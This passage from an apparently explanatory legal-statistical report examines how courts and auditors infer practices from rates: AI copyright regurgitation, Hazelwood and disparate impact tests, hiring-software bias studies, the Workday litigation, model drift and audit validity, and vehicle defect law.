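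If Stein decides that a reasonable jury could distrust the sample, the rarity of regurgitation becomes a disputed fact, and OpenAI would have to win on grounds that do not depend on it. Its lawyers argue that training a model is fair use because it transforms the articles into something new. They also argue that any claim about a particular output needs a separate analysis, so a single 43-word passage might infringe even though the training that made it possible was lawful.

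### Nine songs in Munich

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, on far less evidence, that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers, had brought the case. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court considered the matching text too long and complex to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both the memorised text and the outputs were unlawful copies. The judgment was open to appeal.

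GEMA claimed rights in nine songs and proved copying of those nine, so it did not need to show how often users ask for lyrics or what share of German songs ChatGPT can reproduce. Choosing famous songs would have been cherry-picking only if GEMA had claimed that ChatGPT reproduces most lyrics. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, partly because the simple prompts had contributed so little to the output.

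The Munich result is consistent with OpenAI's figures in New York. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and language models tend to memorise text that recurs in their training data. Two-thirds of the Times works in the case date from before 1981, and most of these probably appear on few sites besides the newspaper's own. A random sample of such works would probably contain few that a model has memorised, even if the same model could reproduce the chorus of a hit song on request.

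## How discrimination law infers a practice from statistics

Discrimination cases usually compare two rates, such as an employer's selection rates for two groups, whereas the copyright disputes concern how often a model does something. American courts have spent about fifty years deciding when a difference between such rates proves a discriminatory practice. They developed their methods for human decisions, but job applicants now rely on them in suits over hiring software.

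### Fifteen teachers out of 405

The Hazelwood School District, in St. Louis County, Missouri, hired its first Black teacher in 1969. In 1973, the federal government sued the district under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits racial discrimination in employment. Title VII had applied to public employers only since March 24, 1972. In the two school years after that date, Hazelwood hired 405 new teachers, 15 of whom (3.7 percent) were Black. A central issue before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) was what that figure proved.

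The Court asked what would have happened if Hazelwood had hired without regard to race from a labour market with a known share of Black teachers. If that share is *p*, the expected number of Black teachers among *n* hires is *np*. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance would typically move the number from *np*, is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*). Following a case it had decided earlier that year, the Court said that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make it doubtful that Hazelwood had hired without regard to race.

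The government wanted to compare Hazelwood with the county and the city of St. Louis together, where 15.4 percent of teachers were Black. At that share, the expected number of Black teachers hired was about 62, with a standard deviation of 7.3, so the 15 Hazelwood hired were 6.5 standard deviations below it. The district wanted to leave out the city, which tried to keep its own teaching staff 50 percent Black. In the county alone, the share was 5.7 percent. The expected number was then 23, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and the shortfall was 1.7 standard deviations.

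The trial judge had used a third comparison, with Hazelwood's pupils, and ruled for the district. The Supreme Court rejected it, holding that the proper comparison is with people qualified to teach. The next table applies the Court's method to all three groups. It also includes a 10 percent share, which Justice Stevens, dissenting, noted in some other districts in the county.

| Comparison group | Black share | Expected among 405 hires | Position of the actual 15 |
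|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9.3 | 1.9 standard deviations above |
| Teachers in the county, without the city | 5.7% | 23.1 | 1.7 below |
| Teachers in some other county districts | 10% | 40.5 | 4.2 below |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | 62.4 | 6.5 below |

The Court sent the case back for the trial court to choose between the two labour markets, and suggested that an intermediate figure might be best. Almost any intermediate figure would have hurt the district, because the shortfall passes two standard deviations when the market is about 6.1 percent Black and three when it is about 7.7 percent. About a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city when the district hired them, which was good evidence for including the city in the market.

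The result also depended on which Hazelwood teachers were counted. Only 22 of the district's 1,231 teachers were Black in 1973–74, more than five standard deviations below the number expected, even using the 5.7 percent figure. But many of those teachers had joined before Title VII applied to the district, and the Court held that an employer must have a chance to show that an imbalance arose before the law applied to it. The best evidence would have been the race of the applicants. In 1972–73, 2,373 people applied for 282 jobs, but the parties disagreed about whether the records showed how many applicants were Black.

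A gap of 1.7 standard deviations does not show that an employer is fair. Stevens pointed out that 15 hires instead of 23 still tends to prove discrimination, if weakly, and Justice Brennan agreed that the district could not use the figure to rebut the government's case. One of Stevens's clerks put the chance of so large a disparity at about 5 percent, which is roughly the chance of a shortfall this large. If a surplus of the same size also counts, the chance is about 8 percent, so whether the result meets a 5 percent threshold depends on whether the expert counts both.

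The labour market in Hazelwood has the same role as the prompt population in a test of an AI model. As in the dispute over ChatGPT's copying, each side has a reason to prefer the comparison that helps it. The Court looked for facts about where Hazelwood's teachers came from, and a tester can similarly ask who uses a model and for what.

### Intent and impact

The government accused Hazelwood of a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, which in that case meant intentional discrimination. A few weeks earlier, in *Teamsters v. United States*, the Court had held that the government must show by a preponderance of the evidence that discrimination was the employer's standard operating procedure, "the regular rather than the unusual practice". This requirement is probably the closest employment law comes to the idea of a disposition, because a few proven incidents are not enough.

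*Teamsters* also held that a gross statistical disparity can be enough for a prima facie case, meaning one that wins unless the employer answers it. The reasoning is that fair hiring should eventually produce a workforce roughly like the population it is drawn from, unless something else explains a difference. The employer can reply that the figures are wrong, or that it made too few decisions to show a regular practice.

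The standard deviation test rules out only luck. A gap of 6.5 standard deviations could still arise if, for example, few Black teachers had applied. Courts deal with this partly by putting the burden on the employer to offer another explanation, and partly by looking at other evidence. The Hazelwood district let each principal hire almost at will, and an appeals court found 16 cases in which the district had not rebutted evidence that it turned down a Black applicant because of race. Stevens thought fair hiring would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 Black teachers, so the statistics and the individual cases suggested similar numbers of victims.

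A disparate impact claim does not require discriminatory intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids such requirements, regardless of the employer's intent, if they disproportionately exclude Black workers and are unrelated to job performance. *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, by the law firm Hinckley Allen, summarises the three steps courts now use to decide these claims. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice has a disparate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

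Disparate impact analysis works well for software because nobody has to decide what a program intended. But a difference in rates is only the first of three steps, and doesn't establish discrimination by itself. In the second step, the employer must provide evidence that the model's scores predict good work. In the third, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available. This may be easier to prove with software than with people, because a vendor can train many versions of a model and compare them. Injury suits over chatbots raise a similar issue of whether a safer design was available.

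### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

In 1978 federal agencies published the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a simple test of adverse impact called the "four-fifths rule". The test divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who succeed, by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. The ratio measures the size of a difference but does not reflect how many people applied.

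A significance test asks whether luck could explain the difference. If two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants have selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *p* is the rate for both groups together, the usual test statistic is:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

If the groups have equal chances, *z* will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time. The test in *Hazelwood* is similar, but it compares hires with a census figure instead of comparing two groups of applicants.

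The two tests often give different results. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The ratio is 0.7, which violates the four-fifths rule, but *z* is only 0.96, and selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. If the employer instead selects 50,000 of 100,000 men and 49,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.98 but *z* is about 4.5. Luck is then a very poor explanation for the difference, though few people would call it serious. At selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, which give a ratio of 0.8, each group needs about 190 applicants for the difference to be statistically significant.

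Investigators therefore look for both practical significance, which the ratio measures, and statistical significance. Requiring both prevents findings based on a handful of decisions or on trivial differences in huge datasets. It also means that a small employer's procedure can be seriously biased without any test of its own records showing it.

The four-fifths rule can also miss a large disparity in rejections, especially when an AI system rarely rejects anyone. If a program approves 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold, even though the program rejects the second group five times as often. Anyone who adapts the rule to a chatbot's refusals or a fraud filter's alerts has to decide which outcome to count, and that decision may determine the result.

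### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of these methods on hiring software. The data come from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play a set of online games. They cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in its database. The models recommended about 58 percent of applications, and employers usually rejected the rest.

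Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people, 56.8 percent from Hispanic people, 53.3 percent from Asian people and 52.5 percent from Black people. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, so with all positions combined, the differences are too small to count as adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, as researchers from pymetrics had already reported. But there were about 640,000 applications from white people and 155,000 from Black people. If each application is independent, the difference between those two groups' rates is about 41 standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

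Bommasani and colleagues argue that combining jobs is a mistake, because American guidelines define adverse impact job by job. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates could still look equal. They therefore tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and flagged it if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96.

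A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would flag about 39 of 772 fair positions. The study therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 percent or less. The correction starts from each result's p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the groups have equal chances. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth. The largest *k* whose p-value is at or below its limit sets the cut-off, and every result up to that rank counts as significant.

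| Group | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removes most of the findings for Hispanic and white applicants but leaves more than half of those for Black and Asian applicants. The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26 percent of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent number for Asian applicants is 29,320.

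Whether to correct depends on how a case came to court. A lawyer who searches 772 positions and sues over the worst one should correct, for the same reason that an accuser should disclose failed prompts. Someone who sues over the one job they applied for has not searched, so the uncorrected test is fairer. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point about regulators, who may choose to investigate particular employers. The correction also doesn't show that the 54 positions it removed from the list for Black applicants are free of disparity. Some of them probably have one, but the evidence is too weak to identify which.

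The study says it probably underestimates adverse impact, because about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race and many positions had too few who did. That is reasonable for the number of positions affected, but the measured rates could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race do better or worse than those who don't. Only 16 percent of applicants said they lived in the United States and more than half gave no country, so American law may not apply to some of the flagged positions. The study is strong evidence on the first step of a disparate impact case, but its data cannot show whether the games predict good work or whether a less discriminatory model was available, which are the other two steps.

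### New York's audits and the Workday case

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain independent bias audits and publish the resulting ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data. An audit of pymetrics that merged data this way could have reported no ratio below 0.90 for these four groups and missed every flagged position. An audit also describes a tool only as it was when the data were collected.

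According to the study, employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't necessarily indicate a violation. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in an audit in December 2025.

The main court case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued in February 2023 after he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected each time. The judge allowed claims of disparate impact but rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230,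 2026).

Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem, because a long run of rejections may show that software marks down something about one applicant without showing that it disfavours a group. The plaintiffs say employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of an offer, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But applicants differ, and one person's results are correlated. Of the 522 people in the pymetrics data who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce.

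In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let people over 40 join Mobley's suit against Workday as a collective. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at that stage as a "low bar". Mobley only had to allege a unified policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". According to Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

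In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify much larger classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three challenged features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data produced in the case do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

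These arguments mostly concern the first step, which requires a disparity tied to a particular practice. The pymetrics results partly support Workday, because they show that employers can use the same vendor without having the same disparity. One vendor's models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions tested. But the results also imply that good overall figures for Workday would not show that every job was free of adverse impact.

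Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Employers without the feature are a sensible comparator, but most applicants everywhere get rejection or silence, so the similarity proves little. A better test would be whether the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants is wider at employers that had enabled the feature, but nobody can run that test without the applicants' ages.

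### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then gave its staff until the end of September to close nearly all pending charges based solely on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Discrimination Charges* (2025). Workers received letters allowing them to sue within 90 days, according to the law firm Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025).

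The agency also lost much of its ability to analyse hiring data. It has eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Seyfarth Shaw also notes that the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, although it supported Mobley with a brief.

In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion calling the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion would treat selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", which would largely relieve employers of their burden at the second step. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced the disparate impact rules without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.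 The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

The statute remains in force, and the department's opinion does not bind courts. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, as the National Law Review noted in an article on a lawsuit challenging the EEOC's closures. The four-fifths rule may lose the EEOC's backing, but the standard deviation test comes from Supreme Court decisions and does not depend on the Guidelines. In practice, plaintiffs lose the help of federal investigations. A rejected applicant rarely knows how software treated anyone else, and a federal agency could have demanded the records before a lawsuit began.

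### Changing only the name

Nobody could ask Hazelwood's principals to repeat their decisions with the applicants' races changed. The nearest equivalent is a correspondence study, in which researchers send employers invented applications under different names. Bommasani and colleagues discuss one in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions. Such a study shows how employers behaved while it ran, but not why they had rejected a particular plaintiff before it.

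Software can repeat a decision exactly if someone has kept the model and the inputs. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 pymetrics models score 939 past applicants, most of whom had applied to only one or two positions. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. A pymetrics model always gives the same gameplay the same score, so one run is enough. A language model's answers vary between runs, so testers have to separate the effect of a name from random variation.

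The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of scores compared, even when there is no bias. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models invented profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and patients, each under six names that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. An early draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which the draft called a substantial disparity, but the expected ratio without any bias is about 2.25. The four-fifths rule has a similar flaw because it compares every group with the most successful one, whose success may be partly luck.

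The final version compares spreads among equal numbers of runs. It also shuffles the name labels at random to measure how often chance produces group differences as large as those observed. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, consistent differences between groups remained in four of the hiring tests. These differences were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs, and names suggesting white men scored lowest. Three of the models came from one company, and Morla and colleagues do not present the result as a general finding about language models.

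Swapping names controls for qualifications far better than anything available in *Hazelwood*, but names also suggest social class, so the test measures a reaction to everything a name conveys. It cannot test for age discrimination, the subject of the Workday collective, because age has to appear in the profile itself. Changing a graduation date, for instance, also changes how much experience a candidate seems to have. The realism of the prompts also matters. Karvonen and Marks, cited by Morla and colleagues, found that instructions against bias reduced disparities in simple hiring tests but stopped working when the prompts included realistic detail.

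A name swap also cannot rule out disparate impact. It shows whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently, which is closer to the issue in *Teamsters* than to the one in *Griggs*. The pymetrics models scored gameplay, not names, so changing a name would not have affected the scores, yet 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. To find such a disparity, testers need results from real applicants or a sample that resembles them. They also have to decide which applicants belong in the comparison, as the trial court had to do for Hazelwood's teachers.

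## When a bias audit stops describing the model

New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit of its hiring software for one year, according to a guide from the city's consumer and worker protection department (NYC DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). That makes sense only if the software behaves much the same all year. An employer whose software runs on a rented language model cannot ensure this, because the model's developer decides when to change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months to see how long its results stayed accurate.

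### The same pitch a year later

In each of the venture capital audit's 248,400 calls, a model received a short startup pitch and had to say whether it would invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names suggested men and women of six origins, and the six universities were three elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries. Combining names and universities gave 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times, or 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran four models on September 14, 2025, six on September 14, 2026, and six again five weeks later, when they also judged five other pitches.

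The main result was a preference for graduates of elite universities. Facchini measures it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered elite graduates €16,950 more on average, a *d* of 0.47. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, with *d* ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. Education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini does not argue that the preference is unfair.

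Three of the four original models became unavailable within nine months. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name, and it no longer gave the same results on identical prompts. Its elite premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, and a premium of 0.30 for French names over white American ones had disappeared.

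The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is weaker than those figures suggest. A joint test of nine effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005). But if the 36 names are treated as a sample of all possible names, none of the nine changes is individually significant after correction for multiple tests. Joint tests of this kind can also produce too many false positives with so few names. Facchini did not record in 2025 which model the server reported using, so the attribution to GPT-4.1 rests on the code that sent the requests.

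In repeat runs five weeks apart, GPT-4.1's elite premium rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a larger change than GPT-4.1's over a year. Either Anthropic changed something or runs vary more than the reported margins imply, and one repeat per model is too few to tell which.

Whether the 2025 audit of GPT-4.1 still describes the model depends on what the audit claimed. The model favoured elite graduates by at least 0.2 on both dates, but it apparently favoured French names on only one of them.

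### Changes that nobody announces

Developers often keep a model's name while changing the model it refers to. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in its changelog, but not in the model's answers. Developers can also change the software, hardware or safety filters around a model without changing the model itself. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that such changes happen a few times a year and can alter a model's output.

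Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced model changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company. They requested one word fragment in reply and the probabilities the model had assigned to the leading candidates. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only when the averages shifted much more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, about 58 percent of endpoints will change at least once during a one-year audit period.

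None of the 37 detected changes was at OpenAI, but the researchers tracked its endpoints for a total of only 6.9 endpoint-years. By the rule of three, the true rate there could be as high as 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. But it costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year, while the alternatives they compared cost $146 to $332.

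Outsiders who suspect that a model has changed have little way to check. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers and found that none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its published safety tests. Such a check is possible in principle. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version is identical.

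### Whether a finding passes to the next model

Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias, but the evidence comes from one version tested on one date. The proposed explanation is that developers train their models on similar text, which reflects the preferences of past investors. If so, replacing a model would not remove the bias, but the existing measurement would no longer describe the model in use.

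The results support this for elite education. Models from five companies all showed the premium, which was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches. But Facchini chose this bias partly because it seemed likely to be large and present in every model, so its persistence is poor evidence that biases in general outlast the models that show them. The French premium is a possible counterexample.

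Regulators have a practical reason to apply an adverse finding to a model's successor, since otherwise a developer could escape it by releasing a new version every few months. European rules already treat some updated versions as the same model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, nothing the original developer does to a model after its main training run, including fine-tuning, creates a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding and do not apply to liability law, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

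According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's voluntary code lets a developer skip external evaluation of a model it can show is "similarly safe" to one that complies. It would be odd to let developers apply favourable findings about one model to another but never unfavourable ones.

The argument against applying a bias finding to a model's successor is that successors differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,000 more. A year later, its successor's gap in funding decisions was 33 points, but the gap in amounts was only about €9,000. A regulator who tracked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk by two-thirds, when the average elite founder's overall advantage had more than doubled. Applying an old finding to a new model can also be unfair to the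 developer. All three combinations without a significant premium involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-4.1 in the study. And if a finding applied to every later model regardless of its behaviour, developers would have less reason to fix the problem.

An old finding should therefore count as a reason to test the successor promptly, and perhaps to require less new evidence than usual, but not as a finding about the successor until someone has run the test.

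### Three kinds of reproducibility

Scientists expect a sound result to be reproducible, but for a language model "reproducible" can mean that the same prompt gives the same output, that the same test gives the same rate of the behaviour, or that a second team using its own prompts reaches the same conclusion.

Identical output is hard to get, even at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 word fragments, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

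The cause is rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Language models add many numbers, in an order that depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities of the next word, and when two words are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. That word then affects the rest of the answer. When the lab rewrote the software to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers matched, but another test with the fixed order took at least 60 percent longer to run.

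*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that answers can diverge even when a server handles one request at a time, because reusing stored work from an earlier request also changes the calculation.

These effects matter less for rates, because small random differences tend to average out over thousands of outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they barely affect candidates whose probability is near 0 or 1, and that they are unlikely to explain why models score differently on benchmarks. But systematic differences do not average out. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A team that repeats another team's test through a different hosting company may therefore get a different rate even if neither made a mistake.

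The third kind is the most demanding, and Facchini's study only approaches it. The six pitches covered different industries, but one researcher wrote them all from one template, with the same names and universities. The closest thing to a second team's test is a study of GPT models by Botelho and Wang, which Facchini cites. They found that the models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win. Facchini found that women received more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch. Both results could be correct, but "the models favour women founders" would oversimplify them.

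An adverse finding about a rate needs the second kind of reproducibility. Nobody should reject such a finding just because the exact outputs cannot be regenerated. Identical outputs would not be enough to establish the rate anyway, since a model might give the same unrepresentative answer every time. A more general finding, for instance that a model discriminates when it judges people, also needs the third kind, because one team's wording might have produced the effect. The first kind is useful mainly when the parties dispute whether a particular transcript is genuine.

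### What a test record must hold

A second team can repeat a test only if the first team kept enough information about it. Facchini's study shows how a good record helps and how gaps in it cause problems.

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date and time of every call | The model may change under the same name, even during a test |
| Model name requested, name returned and hosting company | Facchini lacked the returned names for 2025 and had to use old code and billing records |
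| System prompt, if any, and the full text of every prompt | Facchini's files contain a second version of the prompt, and only the saved text shows that no run used it |
| All settings, including defaults | Some models do not let testers set the temperature, and defaults differ between versions |
| Every attempt, including failures and retries | Readers need the number of attempts to calculate a rate |
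| The grader's instructions and version, and the rules for reading answers | A different grader can produce a different rate from the same outputs |
| The analysis plan and its date | Readers can see which choices the testers made after looking at the data |

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer or customer gives a model before the user's message. Testers often cannot see a consumer chatbot's system prompt. When they can't, they should say so and name the product they tested, because a result from the developer's API may not apply to the chatbot.

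Discarding even a few failures can bias a result. In the runs with six pitches, Claude gave 162 answers in the wrong format, and these were nearly three times as common for founders with minority names. Facchini recovered the decisions from these answers instead of dropping them. Readers can tell that this had a tiny effect on the results only because the record includes the failures.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI also offers a "system fingerprint", a code meant to help users notice changes in its systems. Testers should save this code and any random seed. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that a seed only reduces variation while the model stays the same, and cannot guarantee that the developer will keep serving that model.

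### How long a finding should stand, and who should pay

A properly dated finding remains valid as a record of how the model behaved at that time, even once it no longer supports the inference that the current product behaves the same way. If a model discriminated in September 2025, people it harmed then may still have a claim after the developer retires the model.

New York's one-year limit is easy to administer, but audits of three of Facchini's four original models would have remained valid for more than three months after those models were gone. The city requires employers to publish the date of the audit and the source of the data, but not the version of the model. An employer could therefore comply while relying on an audit of a model that no longer exists.

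The alternative is to tie expiry to events. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks before a significant update. Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation when a model's capabilities or refusals shift beyond a set amount, and lighter duties, such as updating documents, for smaller changes. Such rules work only if someone learns of the change, and developers' promises to give notice are weak. Facchini found that stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. The stated period could be compared with the actual notice in only two cases, OpenAI and Mistral, and both had promised six months but gave three.

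It would be sensible to treat favourable and adverse findings differently. A favourable finding should lapse after a year, or sooner if the model changes significantly, with inexpensive monitoring to catch unannounced changes. Once the developer has had a chance to reply, an adverse finding about a product still on sale should stay in force until a new test shows that the problem has gone. If any update were enough to cancel the finding, a developer could escape it by making a trivial one. The new test should use both the old prompts and fresh ones from the same population, because a developer that knows the old prompts can train its model to pass them.

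Under New York's rules, the employer is responsible for the audit even if a vendor built the tool. This makes some sense because the employer chooses how to use the tool. But the employer doesn't decide when the model changes, and hundreds of employers might pay for the same test. The developer should pay for repeat audits when its changes to the model make them necessary, and the employer should pay when new instructions or a new use do. Someone other than the developer should choose the testers.

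At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues use, 5,400 calls with prompts as short as Facchini's would cost less than ten dollars. Most of the expense is in designing the test, checking the grader and analysing the results, and a good record lets the next team reuse much of that work. Permission may be a bigger obstacle than money. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, and they propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

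## When repeated failures on the road amount to a defect

Courts applying American vehicle-safety law have also had to decide when scattered events reveal a general problem. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer must notify owners of any safety defect in its vehicles, and since 1974 it must also repair the defect for free. A recall covers every vehicle of the affected type, although most would never have failed. The Act defines a defect circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials", so courts have had to work out how many failures are enough and which ones count.

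### Broken wheels on overloaded trucks

In the early 1960s, General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with campers, and denied that the wheel was defective. The government sued to make GM notify the owners, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the dispute in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975).

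The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have produced 707 statements reporting 1,503 broken wheels. GM had installed 810,000 of the wheels, so about one in 1,900 had failed by the lower count and one in 540 by the higher. The true rate was probably higher than either, because neither count includes owners who never reported a failure.

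The appeals court held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes any abuse by owners that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Failures from age and wear don't count. The court rejected both the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures proves a defect regardless of the cause and GM's argument that only failures in trucks loaded within the manual's limits should count.

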